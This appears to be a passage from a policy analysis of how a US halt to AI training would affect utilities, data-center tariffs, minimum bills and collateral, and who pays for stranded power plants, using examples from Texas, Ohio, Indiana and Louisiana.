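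Only a small part of the 474 GW was close to using any electricity. By late July the total had reached 498 GW, which Baxtel's *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* breaks down by class. ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that the audit covers 250 to 300 projects totaling about 200 GW, which is close to the sum of the second and third rows below.

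| Group of requests | Number | Load |
|---|---|---|
| All large loads in late July | 688 | 498 GW |
| Preliminarily eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Undecided, or eligible only for an allocation after study | 176 | 139 GW |
| Neither | 362 | 294 GW |
| Finished except for ERCOT's approval to draw power, due by the end of 2026 | 17 | 6.6 GW |

The 17 projects would reach their combined peak of 6.6 GW only after about five years, adding about 1.3 GW a year if they grew steadily.

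Utility Dive reported a BloombergNEF estimate that the pause put 49.8 GW at risk of delay, about 20% of the US data center pipeline. But more than 70% of the Texas capacity BloombergNEF tracked was at an early stage, and it expected only about 1.2 GW to open on the ERCOT grid between the second quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. The 1.2 GW figure is a better guide to what a pause of several months would delay right away.

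BloombergNEF also estimated that data centers could lose up to $8 billion in revenue by the first quarter of 2027. It assumed that 60% of the delayed capacity was for AI and that AI computing earns $1.76 billion per gigawatt per month. On those assumptions, a delay of 1.2 GW would lose about $1.27 billion a month, so $8 billion is roughly the loss if all of it opened a little over six months late. Companies could reduce the loss by installing their chips somewhere else, if they could find space and power.

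ERCOT had already planned to check developers' claims during Batch Zero, but the order made the check a condition of proceeding. On August 20, regulators approved the delays ERCOT had asked for. ERCOT told them it would miss the April 9, 2027, deadline for the Batch Zero study and could not yet give a new date, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026). On September 3, it issued conditional classifications (Baker Botts, 2026), which developers had three business days to dispute. A false or missing answer in the audit can make a project ineligible.

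The audit was still under way in early December. ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page still listed verification as a step that projects had to complete before their final classification. ERCOT planned to file its reports on December 10, a week before regulators were due to discuss them.

Part of the audit has a weak legal basis. Abbott said the state must refuse connections to projects that failed to comply, but regulators conceded to a Texas House committee that they had no explicit authority over the community questions, such as those on water and noise. They would rely on voluntary answers, according to *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes* (Warner and Thornton, 2026). Checks on whether a project qualifies for Batch Zero have a stronger legal basis because regulators had already approved the rules for qualifying.

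A developer could pass the audit and still find its campus less profitable than expected, because a senior member of the House committee planned a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers. The exemption is projected to cost $3.3 billion in the 2028–2029 budget period, according to DLA Piper's *Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit* (2026).

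### New York's moratorium

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centers, for up to a year, according to S&P Global. Utility Dive instead describes the measure as a halt to new approvals while the state writes development rules. The difference matters most for half-built sites, because a developer that already had its approvals could keep building if the state stopped only new approvals.

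New York's moratorium should end by July 2027 unless the state extends it. A one-year pause is shorter than the usual wait for a large transformer, so a developer that still wanted to build in the state would have little reason to cancel its order. The proposed federal moratorium has no set end date.

New York is also a weaker test than Texas, the country's second-largest data center market after Virginia. Companies can build in another state instead, although this may be getting harder, since lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay new data centers as of July. Little is publicly known about what developers in New York have done with their equipment orders and power contracts.

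### How developers, lenders and utilities responded

Most of the public evidence suggests that developers in Texas tried to keep their places in the queue. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that within a week of the order, a growing group of developers, including Skybox and the bitcoin miner Mara, had committed to the governor's standards, and power companies had endorsed the batch process. The commitments were partly good public relations, but the law firm Seyfarth pointed out that serious developers could also benefit from an audit that removed weaker projects from the queue.

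Developers had little reason to cancel equipment orders while they expected the pause to be short. ERCOT said in August that verification would take several months but less than nine. GE Vernova's queue for gas turbines kept growing that autumn, which fits this view, although the company has customers worldwide. The pause also did not automatically release anyone from a contract.

Lenders' decisions are mostly private, so the best evidence is the advice they received. Foley told them to allow for open-ended delays, watch each project's audit status and release money only as projects reached milestones. If lenders made passing the audit one of those milestones, some developers couldn't borrow to pay for equipment until ERCOT had confirmed their place in the queue, but they needed equipment orders to support their claim to that place. A large technology company could use its own cash, while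 a small developer might have to sell the project.

Utilities had to help verify their customers' claims and could not start supplying the finished sites. The pause also delayed ERCOT's long-term load forecast, which influences which lines and other equipment get built. A halt could do the same on a larger scale. Planners would not know which campuses to include, so they might postpone regional lines that other customers also need.

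The two pauses only partly resemble a training halt. They blocked new connections or construction but let companies keep training models in existing data centers. Developers still expected to need the power, and they could look for it in other states or off the grid. In a nationwide training halt, utilities could keep approving connections while developers lost much of their reason to want them.

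Developers' willingness to keep paying for places in the Texas queue is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if they expected no new models for five years. The pause is better evidence about the early months of a halt, when owners don't know how long it will last. Deposits and eligibility rules gave developers in Texas reasons to keep their places at first, but in a longer halt they would have to decide again at each new payment or construction deadline.

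## Minimum bills, exit fees and collateral

Once a data center is connected to the grid, most of what it owes the utility comes from its electric service contract. Many American utilities now put their biggest new customers on a large-load tariff, a set of regulated terms that usually includes a minimum bill, a long contract, an exit fee and collateral. If AI training halted, these terms would determine how much a company still owed and how much of that the utility could collect.

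AEP Ohio, part of American Electric Power, has one of the best-documented tariffs. In March 2023, facing about 30,000 MW of expected data center load, it stopped signing up new data centers. It later asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) to make them pay for 90% to 95% of their projected demand for ten years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*. After a 14-month dispute, the PUCO approved a milder settlement in July 2025, according to the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*.

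### AEP Ohio's terms

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* covers new data centers above 25 MW and expansions of that size. A large customer pays a monthly price for each kilowatt of demand, on top of the energy it uses. A data center of about 117 MW or more must pay for at least 85% of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses none. The previous minimum was 65%. Smaller sites have a lower minimum, so a 50 MW data center pays for at least 36 MW, or about 73%. Billed demand also can't fall below 85% of the customer's highest monthly demand in the previous 11 months.

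A new campus fills up gradually, so the contract allows a ramp period of up to four years, with a lower capacity in each. The contract then runs for another eight years. For a 1,000 MW campus, at an assumed charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, the minimum bills would be:

| Contract year | Contracted capacity | Minimum the customer pays for | Minimum bill for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MW | 425 MW | $51 million |
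| 2 | 650 MW | 552.5 MW | $66 million |
| 3 | 800 MW | 680 MW | $82 million |
| 4 | 900 MW | 765 MW | $92 million |
| 5–12 | 1,000 MW | 850 MW | $102 million |

The total is about $1.11 billion. When the customer signs the contract, it has to provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of that ($553 million). It can avoid this only if it has a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's and holds more than ten times the required collateral in cash (more than $5.5 billion).

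A customer that needs less power can ask AEP Ohio to assign up to 25% of its capacity to another data center on the same tariff. The new customer must meet the collateral rules and pay for any extra equipment, but it may not pay the old customer for the capacity. Giving up 250 MW in this example would save $25.5 million a year. But in a broad halt, few data centers would want more power, and a factory wouldn't qualify because it takes service under a different tariff. The old customer would also have to wait before reserving replacement capacity, so a developer that expected to resume training might prefer to keep paying.

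Study fees cut AEP Ohio's forecast from 30 GW to 13 GW, and its queue kept shrinking afterward. After seeing the studies and service plans, developers signed agreements for only 5.642 GW, according to the radio station WOWO. Including contracts signed before the tariff, the utility expects roughly 18 GW of projects by 2035, while its customers' combined peak demand has recently been between 8 and 10.5 GW. Ohio manufacturers argue that the original 30 GW was speculative, and if they are right, the tariff mostly removed projects that would not have been built anyway.

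### What a halt would cost the customer

Suppose a halt begins when the 1,000 MW campus has seven years left on its contract. The minimum bill is 850,000 kW × $10, or $8.5 million a month, which comes to $714 million over seven years. The exit fee is 36 months of minimum charges, or $306 million, so leaving appears to save $408 million.

The exit fee would save the customer nothing. The customer can use it only after completing five years beyond the ramp, and with seven years left it has completed one. It would have to pay the minimum for four more years, which comes to $408 million, and then the $306 million fee, which equals the minimum for the three remaining years. The total is $714 million, the same as paying the minimum for all seven years. The fee's main use is to fix an end date, since the contract otherwise continues after its initial term until one side gives three years' notice.

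The amount of unused capacity the campus would pay for under its minimum bill depends on the kind of halt. In the earlier base case for a training ban, the campus still draws 840 MW, so it would pay for only 10 MW it didn't use. If all work stopped and the idle servers drew 200 MW, it would pay $78 million a year for 650 MW of unused capacity. If a construction moratorium froze the campus at 400 MW, it would pay $54 million a year after the ramp ended for 450 MW it couldn't legally use.

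The largest technology companies could easily afford the minimum bill, which for a full year is about 0.1% of Microsoft's 2025 profit. Paying it also keeps the capacity reserved, so a solvent customer would probably stay through a halt of a few years, and its connection would be ready when training resumed.

Before a campus starts taking power, its developer signs a letter agreeing to repay all of AEP Ohio's construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. The service contract starts only when the equipment is in place. If that equipment cost $200 million, a developer that cancelled just before the contract started would owe $200 million, while the minimum bills under the contract add up to $1.11 billion. Unless AEP Ohio could still enforce the service agreement, a developer that expected a long halt would have a strong reason to cancel before the contract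 started. In a two-year halt, even a developer that planned to return would exceed the 12-month limit and owe the construction costs.

### Why the Ohio tariff doesn't pay for power plants

Ohio law lets customers choose who supplies their electricity, so AEP Ohio mainly charges data centers for delivering it. A data center that chooses no supplier gets default service from the utility. In August 2026, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered AEP Ohio to buy power separately for any data center returning to that service and to charge it the whole cost (PUCO, 2026). The data center also has to give 180 days' notice.

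These rules protect other customers' bills while the data center is using power. They do not help a company that built a power plant nearby because it expected the demand. If the data center shut down, it would still pay for the wires, but the plant's owner would have to rely on a private contract or market prices.

In states where utilities own power plants, the tariff can cover those plants too. Dominion Energy Virginia, which serves the country's largest data center market, will introduce a rate called GS-5 in January 2027. *Large Load Tariff Whitepaper* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its terms, including a 25 MW threshold, a 14-year contract with a four-year ramp, and minimum charges for both generation and wires. Virginia's regulators set the minimum at 85% of contracted demand for wires and 60% for generation. A lower minimum for generation is reasonable because Dominion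 can sell spare power or postpone its next plant, while a spare line to a closed campus has few uses.

Indiana Michigan Power, another American Electric Power utility, agreed on its terms in November 2024 with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer advocates, according to Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* (2024). The settlement raised the minimum from about a third of the expected bill to two-thirds. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* gives one advocate's estimate that a 1,000 MW data center could expect to pay $492 million a year and would owe at least $332 million however little power it used, up from $173 million under the old terms.

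The $10 charge in the Ohio example is a round number because AEP Ohio has no single rate that would hold for 12 years. The utility updates its transmission charge every year using forecasts of each customer class's demand, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Ohio Uses Seemingly Inflated Small Business Load Forecasts* (2026). The table applies other utilities' rates to 1,000 MW of contracted capacity to show how much the result could vary. Oncor, which runs power lines in Texas, had no minimum bill in the rate that Feng and colleagues studied, so the table assumes one of 85%. Dominion's result is a range because it has two different minimums.

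| Rate | What it pays for | Minimum per year | Over seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per kilowatt per month, assumed | Wires | $102 million | $714 million |
| Oncor, $44 per kilowatt per year | Wires | $37 million | $262 million |
| Dominion GS-5, $244 per kilowatt per year | Wires and power plants | $146–207 million | $1.0–1.5 billion |
| Indiana Michigan Power | Wires and power plants | $332 million | $2.3 billion |

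Some utilities still have much weaker terms. Georgia Power's main rate for large data centers charges for energy but not separately for demand, and Feng and colleagues list no minimum bill for it. A data center that stopped using power would owe very little unless its own contract with Georgia Power set a minimum bill.

### The AES Indiana deal with Google

Some of the largest customers negotiate their own contracts. On October 7, 2026, the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC) approved AES Indiana's plan to serve a Google data center in Monrovia. According to AES Indiana's *Google pays for what Google needs*, the contract lasts at least 15 years and includes minimum demand, financial guarantees and exit provisions that leave any stranded costs with Google. The first phase is 390 MW, but a consumer advocate cited in Indiana Public Media's *Activist group blasts energy project related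 to Monrovia data center* (2026) said other filings point to an eventual 1,200 MW.

By AES Indiana's figures, a halt would shrink other customers' gain from the Google deal but not turn it into a loss. The utility expects Google to contribute more than $770 million toward the utility's fixed costs over the contract at forecast demand, but only about $300 million at minimum demand, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. Spread evenly over 533,000 customers and 15 years, those contributions come to about $96 a year per customer at forecast demand and $38 at the minimum.

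The companies and the regulators say Google will cover all the costs, but the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, fears that ratepayers could pay for $74 million of transmission upgrades (Cassel, *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia*, 2026), a tenth of the $737 million project. In June, the coalition asked regulators to make Google pay for all the network upgrades even if the data center closed early (*IURC Must Prioritize Public Interest in AES Indiana Data Center Proposal*, 2026), which suggests that the proposed contract did not require this.

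Part of the disagreement is about which costs are Google's. Local equipment is fairly easy to trace to one data center, but regional upgrades also help other customers (Paullin 2026, *Are data centers really paying their share?*). The public can't check the exact split because AES Indiana asked to keep confidential the rates, the contract length and the name of the Google affiliate that signed the contract. Which affiliate signed would matter a great deal in a default, since a small subsidiary might have few assets of its own.

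The deal has also reopened a decision about other customers' prices. The coalition says AES Indiana played down the chance of a large data center during its last rate case while it was signing agreements with Google. In September, the IURC agreed to take more evidence in that case, according to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026). If the IURC lowers other customers' prices because it expects money from Google, and a halt then cuts Google's payments to the minimum, AES Indiana could ask to raise those prices again.

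### Customers that might not pay

The new terms don't apply to most of the data center load that AEP Ohio expects, because data centers that the utility already served or had agreed to serve are exempt. AEP Ohio has warned that this exemption could change. If 5,642 MW of the expected 18,000 MW falls under the new tariff, more than two-thirds is under older contracts. A 1,000 MW customer with the old 65% minimum would owe $78 million a year instead of $102 million, and would not have had to meet the stricter collateral rules.

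Many developers also set up a separate company for each campus. Even Google used a "special purpose entity" for a contract with Indiana Michigan Power, according to the IURC's *Order of the Commission* (2026). Such a company may own little besides the campus and a lease with an AI company. If the tenant stopped paying rent, the project company could go bankrupt and abandon its electric service contract. The utility would keep the collateral and, along with the other creditors, file a claim for the rest of what it was owed. AEP Ohio counts a parent company's finances in its credit test only if the parent also signs the contract, so a project company can't rely on its parent's credit rating without making the parent liable.

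The collateral would often be less than the customer still owed. When the 1,000 MW campus finishes its ramp, it still owes $816 million in minimum bills and, if the amount hasn't changed, has $553 million of collateral posted. A default then would leave $263 million uncovered. With seven years left, the gap would be $161 million, and it would close when about five and a half years remained. A financially weak project company that defaulted before then would therefore pay less than Microsoft, which would have to pay the full amount.

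Indiana Michigan Power requires collateral equal to 24 times the customer's highest monthly bill, excluding fuel. The utility recalculates it every year, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indiana ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*. For the 1,000 MW data center, the collateral would normally be less than $984 million, which is two years of expected bills including fuel. Ten years of minimum bills would total $3.3 billion. The utility might not lose the whole difference, because it could sell the spare power and find new customers for some of the equipment.

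A halt could cause many defaults at once. If every customer behind the 5,642 MW posted collateral and then defaulted at the end of its ramp, the shortfall at $10 per kilowatt would be about $1.5 billion. That is an extreme case, since companies like Google and Amazon would almost certainly keep paying. A more realistic danger is that one mid-sized company is responsible for the bills at many campuses. If ten utilities each used AEP Ohio's test for a 1,000 MW contract, a company with the required credit ratings and $6 billion in cash could pass all ten tests while owing $11 billion in minimum bills. Rating agencies might notice this and lower its rating, but AEP Ohio's published terms require collateral when the customer signs and don't mention a later check.

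### Whether regulators would enforce the charges

Customers would probably ask for relief if the government ordered the halt. AEP Ohio's terms require a customer to pay the minimum bill even if it is "choosing to curtail, reduce, suspend or terminate service." A company under a legal ban could argue that it had not chosen to do any of these. That argument is weak if the law bans only training, because the company could still use the power for inference, and stronger if the law shuts the whole site.

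The company could also ask the PUCO to change the rules. Under AEP Ohio's (2026) tariff book, the commission can cancel or modify rates and regulations. A utility regulator can often rewrite a tariff, whereas a court deciding a private power contract, as in the Indiana coal case, has to work with the terms the parties agreed on. The PUCO would face pressure from both sides, because AEP Ohio would still have to pay for the lines, and any charge the commission waived for data centers could end up on other customers' bills.

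One compromise would be to suspend the minimum bill during the halt and add the missing time to the end of the contract. For the campus with seven years left, moving two years of payments to the end would cost the utility about $70 million in today's money, at a 7% discount rate, if the customer was still in business to pay. Waiving those payments would cost it $204 million. There is a partial precedent in Ohio, where customers can already ask for a different contract length if the utility's equipment is late.

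### The industry's objections

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association argues that the tariff discriminates against one kind of customer and sets a precedent that utilities could use against factories. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also challenged the PUCO's decision, and the commission turned them down, according to News 5 Cleveland. The association then appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, according to its *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025). AEP Ohio told Mahoning Matters that it was "confused" by the appeal, because the tariff protects manufacturers from paying for equipment that data centers abandon.

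The manufacturers have a point, since a factory and a data center that draw the same power need much the same wires. But a possible halt is a reason to treat them differently, because a single law could cut demand at every AI data center in Ohio at once, while a steelworks and a car plant seldom close for the same reason. Indiana Michigan Power avoided the problem by applying its terms to all very large customers, whatever their business.

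In March 2026, the state's consumer advocate filed a brief defending the tariff, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). No ruling has been publicly reported since. If the court overturned the tariff, customers that signed under it would probably try to reopen their contracts.

The other main objection is that strict terms drive investment away. The Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) that the 85% minimum, 12-year contracts and exit penalties could send data centers to other states. The drop in AEP Ohio's queue fits this view and the utility's equally well, because the totals don't distinguish a serious developer that left for another state from a speculator that gave up.

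The minimum bill should not deter a developer that is confident of using its power, since a busy data center would pay that much anyway. The collateral is a bigger obstacle, especially for small developers, who would have to post $553 million or find a guarantor before their campus earned anything. Some of the developers it deters might have been the most likely to default in a halt.

Utilities also have reasons to offer easier terms. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes how utilities compete for technology companies and can pay for discounts by raising other customers' prices. If strict terms in Ohio sent developers to utilities that require low minimum bills and little collateral, some of the potential losses from a halt would shift from Ohio's ratepayers to those utilities' ratepayers.

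## Who pays for utility plants left without customers

If a data center's payments stop or fall short, the utility still owns what it built to serve the data center. State regulators then decide how to split the remaining cost between the utility's other customers and its shareholders.

### How a utility gets its money back

Regulators set prices so that a utility can cover its costs each year. For a single plant, leaving out fuel and taxes, the yearly charge is:

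running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × unrecovered cost)

Depreciation spreads the cost of building the plant over its expected life. The unrecovered cost is the plant's share of the rate base, and it shrinks as customers pay. The allowed return on that balance covers lenders' interest and shareholders' profit.

Suppose a plant costs $2 billion, lasts 40 years and earns an 8% return. Customers pay $50 million a year for depreciation. In the first year they also pay a return of $160 million, for a total of $210 million before running costs. By the 15th year the undepreciated balance has fallen, and the total is $154 million.

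Regulators have two main grounds for refusing to put a cost on customers' bills. One is the prudence test, which lets a utility recover its spending only if the decision to spend was reasonable given what it knew, or should have known, at the time. A utility that built a plant for a solvent technology company in 2026 would probably pass, even if a halt began a year later. But the test also covers the decision to keep building, so a utility that went on spending for a year after a ban, with no other likely customer, might not recover that year's costs.

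Under the "used and useful" test, customers pay only for equipment that serves them. States differ in how strictly they apply it. Under a strict reading, customers don't pay for a half-built plant, even if starting it was sensible. Regulators often compromise by letting the utility recover its spending on a cancelled plant from customers over several years, without earning a return on that money.

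States also differ on when customers start to pay. Traditionally, a utility adds the cost of financing construction to the price of the plant and collects it from customers after the plant opens. Some states let the utility charge customers for financing during construction. This lowers the plant's final price and reassures lenders, but customers may pay for years toward a plant that never opens.

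### Why a utility might finish a plant nobody needs

These rules can give a utility a reason to finish a plant that it should cancel. Suppose it has spent $1.2 billion on a $2 billion plant when a halt removes the customer. Finishing would cost another $0.8 billion, and the completed plant would be worth $0.5 billion to everyone else, so cancelling would save $0.3 billion overall.

The table shows who bears the cost under different rules, in present value at an 8% discount rate. It assumes that regulators would let the utility put the whole cost of a finished plant into its rate base.

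| Decision | Cost to customers | Cost to shareholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the plant | $1.5 billion | None | $1.5 billion |
| Cancel, recover the money over ten years without a return | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Cancel, recover the money with a return | $1.2 billion | None | $1.2 billion |
| Cancel, recover nothing | None | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

Under the common compromise in the second row, cancelling saves customers $0.7 billion but costs shareholders $0.4 billion, so the utility would rather finish the plant. Allowing no recovery strengthens that preference. Allowing full recovery with a return removes it, unless the allowed return is higher than the utility needs to attract investors. However, full recovery also means shareholders bear no risk for having started the plant.

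Regulators could review every unfinished plant as soon as a halt began and refuse to let utilities charge customers for further work that wasn't worth its cost. They would have to move quickly, because a contested case often takes about a year, and a utility can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a large plant in that time.

### The gap between a contract and a plant's life

A customer can fulfill its contract and still leave large costs unpaid, because the contract may end long before the equipment built to serve it wears out. According to Kelly-Detwiler, data center contracts typically run for 12 to 15 years at full load after a ramp of four or five years, while utility equipment often lasts more than 30 or 40. Klaus and MacCarthy (2025), in *Boom or bust*, found the same mismatch between gas plants, which typically run for 30 years, and contracts of 10 or 15.

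If the $2 billion plant opens on the day a 15-year contract starts, customers have repaid $750 million of its cost when the contract ends, and $1.25 billion remains. An earlier departure leaves more:

| Data center leaves after | Cost still unrecovered | Charge to other customers in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.75 billion | $190 million |
| 10 years | $1.5 billion | $170 million |
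| 15 years | $1.25 billion | $150 million |
| 25 years | $0.75 billion | $110 million |

An exit fee would reduce the first two balances, and selling the plant's power would reduce all of them. If the utility had a million other customers and received no money from either source, the charge after 15 years would be $12.50 a month per customer.

By then the data center would have paid about $2.7 billion for a $2 billion plant, because most of its payments went toward the return, just as early mortgage payments go mostly toward interest. A technology company could reasonably think it had paid for the plant, while other customers could fairly complain about the $1.25 billion.

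The utility could close the gap by depreciating the plant over the 15 years of the contract. The data center's first-year charge would rise from $210 million to $293 million, and its total payments from $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion, but no plant costs would be left to recover when the contract ended. The extra $550 million is small next to the cost of the chips in a large data center. Faster depreciation would help less if the customer defaulted early, since the utility would still have two-thirds of the plant's cost to recover after five years.

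### Entergy's plants for Meta

This gap involves billions of dollars for the gas plants Entergy Louisiana is building to serve Meta's Hyperion campus. State regulators approved the first three plants, totaling 2,262 MW, in August 2025. According to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025), Meta's contract lasts 15 years, and consultants for the regulators said the contract's minimum bills would cover "100% of the cost" of the plants.

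Kunkel (2025), who testified for consumer and environmental groups, explained that Entergy had designed the minimum bills in its contract with Meta to cover the plants' yearly charges while the contract lasted. They don't cover the balance still owed on the plants when the contract ends. The contract also includes a termination fee, but Meta would not agree to one that covered the full cost.

The expected cost of this first phase rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May 2026 (Arbaje, 2026, *Meta Hides Data Center Info As it Pushes More Risks*). One of the plants was over its original budget in November (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*). If Entergy depreciated the full $4.4 billion evenly over 30 years, and the plants were 12 years old when the contract ended, about $2.6 billion would remain undepreciated.

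Entergy now wants to build seven more plants, totaling 5,278 MW, for an expansion of the campus. They would cost $12.9 billion, or more than $15 billion with batteries and power lines. Meta's contract for the expansion would run for 20 years, but Entergy would depreciate three of the plants over 32 years and the other four over 20. Entergy expects customers to have paid for about 75% of the plants and batteries when the contract ends. Arbaje calculates that about $3.4 billion would still have to be paid.

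Much more of the plants' cost would remain unpaid if Meta left early. Arbaje, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the plan, points to a clause on "retained generators." Under this clause, if Meta ended the contract, Entergy could ask to keep the plants and charge other customers for the unpaid cost. Entergy's shareholders can earn about 9.7% on its construction projects, so the company would have a financial reason to keep plants its other customers didn't need.

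Entergy calculates that the expansion would benefit other customers by $1.9 billion over 20 years, or by $991 million if Meta didn't renew its contract. But total costs are $28.5 billion, so an overrun of only 3.5% would erase the smaller benefit. If a halt led Meta to end the contract in its first few years, other customers could lose much more.

Other customers could pay more even if Meta kept paying its minimum bills. Entergy plans to reserve space on gas pipelines for the new plants at a fixed cost, which Meta's minimum bills don't include, and to charge all customers for it according to how much electricity they use. If a data center that used 40% of a utility's electricity shut down, the other customers' share of the pipeline bill would rise from 60% to 100%, so they would pay two-thirds more.

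It also matters which company owes the money. Meta's subsidiary Laidley signed the first contract, and a company called Beignet has since taken over Laidley as part of a financing deal with the investment firm Blue Owl. Earthjustice's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms* states that Meta rents the data center and can leave the lease every four years. Meta has guaranteed its payments to Blue Owl and the bondholders. Entergy says Meta also guarantees the electric contract, but critics doubt that the protections are fully enforceable. If Meta gave up the lease during a halt, Laidley would lose its tenant, and the guarantee on the electric contract would matter a great deal.

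In a settlement filed on December 4, 2026, Meta's subsidiaries agreed to pay $331 million more to resolve a dispute over Cottonwood, a 1,263 MW gas plant in Texas that Entergy wants to buy. *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that the settlement would cut the plant's first-year cost to a typical household from $7.27 a month to $3.60. One subsidiary, Laidley, would pay $238 million toward another Entergy plant during its construction, and a second would pay $93 million through its electric bills.

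Any part of Laidley's contribution paid before a halt would keep protecting other customers, because it would permanently reduce the investment on which they pay a return. But the $93 million would depend on the second data center continuing to pay its bills.

Regulators are due to vote on Cottonwood and the seven plants on December 16. Three groups have asked a court to stop the commission from using its fast-track process for the seven plants (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

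### Georgia, Kentucky and the 191 GW estimate

In December 2025, Georgia's regulators allowed Georgia Power to add about 10 GW of capacity, largely for data centers, at a construction cost of more than $16 billion. The commission's staff had warned that much of the expected demand was speculative. Energy Central's *Georgia Power’s large load pipeline shrinks by 6 GW* reports that the utility's pipeline of large projects had just shrunk by 6 GW in one quarter and that 33 projects had dropped out since 2023. But signed contracts had grown slightly, so the remaining projects may have been more serious.

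As part of the approval, Georgia Power agreed to use money from large customers to cut a typical household's bill by about $8.50 a month for three years, starting in 2029. When those three years end, the utility will still have decades of plant costs to recover. If a halt left many of the plants without customers in the 2030s, households could lose the discount and then face higher bills.

Kentucky's regulators were more cautious in October 2025, when they attached conditions to their approval of gas plants for Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities. The companies planned two 645 MW plants, costing about $2.8 billion in total, and expected data centers to provide much of the new demand. To protect ratepayers if AI training halted, a condition would have to tie spending to signed contracts or limit what the utility could recover if the customers disappeared. Requiring progress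 reports would at least give regulators an early chance to stop the work.

Orennia estimated in November 2026 that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faced new political risk. Wilden reports that this capacity is concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which suggests where such losses might occur. In Ohio and most of Texas, the utilities that own the wires generally don't own power plants, so in a slowdown their ratepayers would pay mainly for unused lines, and private investors would lose money on plants. In Georgia, the same utility owns both, so its ratepayers could pay for both.

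The 191 GW total probably overstates the danger. Vistra's chief executive said speculative developers had inflated connection queues, especially in Texas (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). If developers would have built only a quarter to a half of the total even without a halt, the exposure is about 50 to 95 GW, which is still several times the data center capacity now operating in the main US markets.

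### What happened to customers and shareholders in past cancellations

In South Carolina, customers are still paying for two nuclear reactors that never opened. South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G), an investor-owned utility, and Santee Cooper, a state-owned one, were adding them to the V.C. Summer plant. A 2007 state law let SCE&G charge customers for financing costs during construction, and the utility raised its rates nine times to do so. By 2017, the project made up about 18% of its customers' electric bills. The owners had spent about $9 billion when they abandoned the project that July, a few months after Westinghouse, the reactors' designer, filed for bankruptcy.

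SCE&G's customers had already paid about $2 billion. In 2018, regulators let Dominion Energy, which was buying the utility's parent company, collect roughly another $2.3 billion over 20 years. Shareholders also lost heavily through write-offs and a fall in the parent company's share price. In 2025, Santee Cooper offered the unfinished reactors to companies that might complete them and chose the investment firm Brookfield for negotiations. Customers might eventually get some value from the project, but they had been paying for it throughout the years when construction was stopped.

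A utility that lost its customer because of a new federal law would have a stronger claim to recover its costs than the utility behind V.C. Summer had, because it would have done nothing wrong. At V.C. Summer, executives had misled the public about the project's progress, and the former chief executive went to prison.

Santee Cooper has no shareholders, so its customers could share the loss only with its partner. Customers of cooperatives are in the same position because they own the utility. Utility Dive reports that the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative expected data centers to account for more than 95% of its energy sales by 2032. The cooperative buys its power instead of owning plants, but a halt could still leave a small number of households paying for substations and long-term power contracts sized for much higher sales.

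In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court let Pennsylvania put the cost of cancelled nuclear reactors on a utility's shareholders. Duquesne, a Pennsylvania utility, had spent about $35 million on its share of four planned reactors in Ohio that it and its partners cancelled in 1980. State regulators agreed that the spending had been prudent and let Duquesne recover it from customers over ten years. But the state's highest court ruled that this violated a state law against charging customers for plants that were not "used and useful".

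The justices considered the overall effect on the company instead of judging each cost separately. The loss equaled about 1.9% of Duquesne's rate base and cut its yearly revenue by only 0.4%, too little to threaten its finances. The Court also warned that a state might violate the Constitution if it arbitrarily switched rules so that investors bore the losses on bad projects but were denied the gains on good ones.

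The decision therefore gives states room to make shareholders pay, but less room when the loss is very large. Suppose Louisiana refused to let Entergy charge anyone for the seven proposed plants after a halt. At the first-year rate in the 40-year example, the $12.9 billion of plants would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Entergy Louisiana was collecting $3.3 billion a year for all its costs in 2025, according to Kunkel. Losing $1.4 billion a year could bankrupt the utility, and Entergy would have a much better constitutional argument than Duquesne had. Regulators would probably let it charge customers for at least part of the cost, if only because the state would still need a working utility.

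### Whether a government that orders a halt would have to pay

Germany compensated power companies after ordering them to close their reactors. In 2010, the government had extended the reactors' legal lives. It reversed that decision after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, closing eight reactors almost immediately and setting deadlines for the other nine, and the companies sued.

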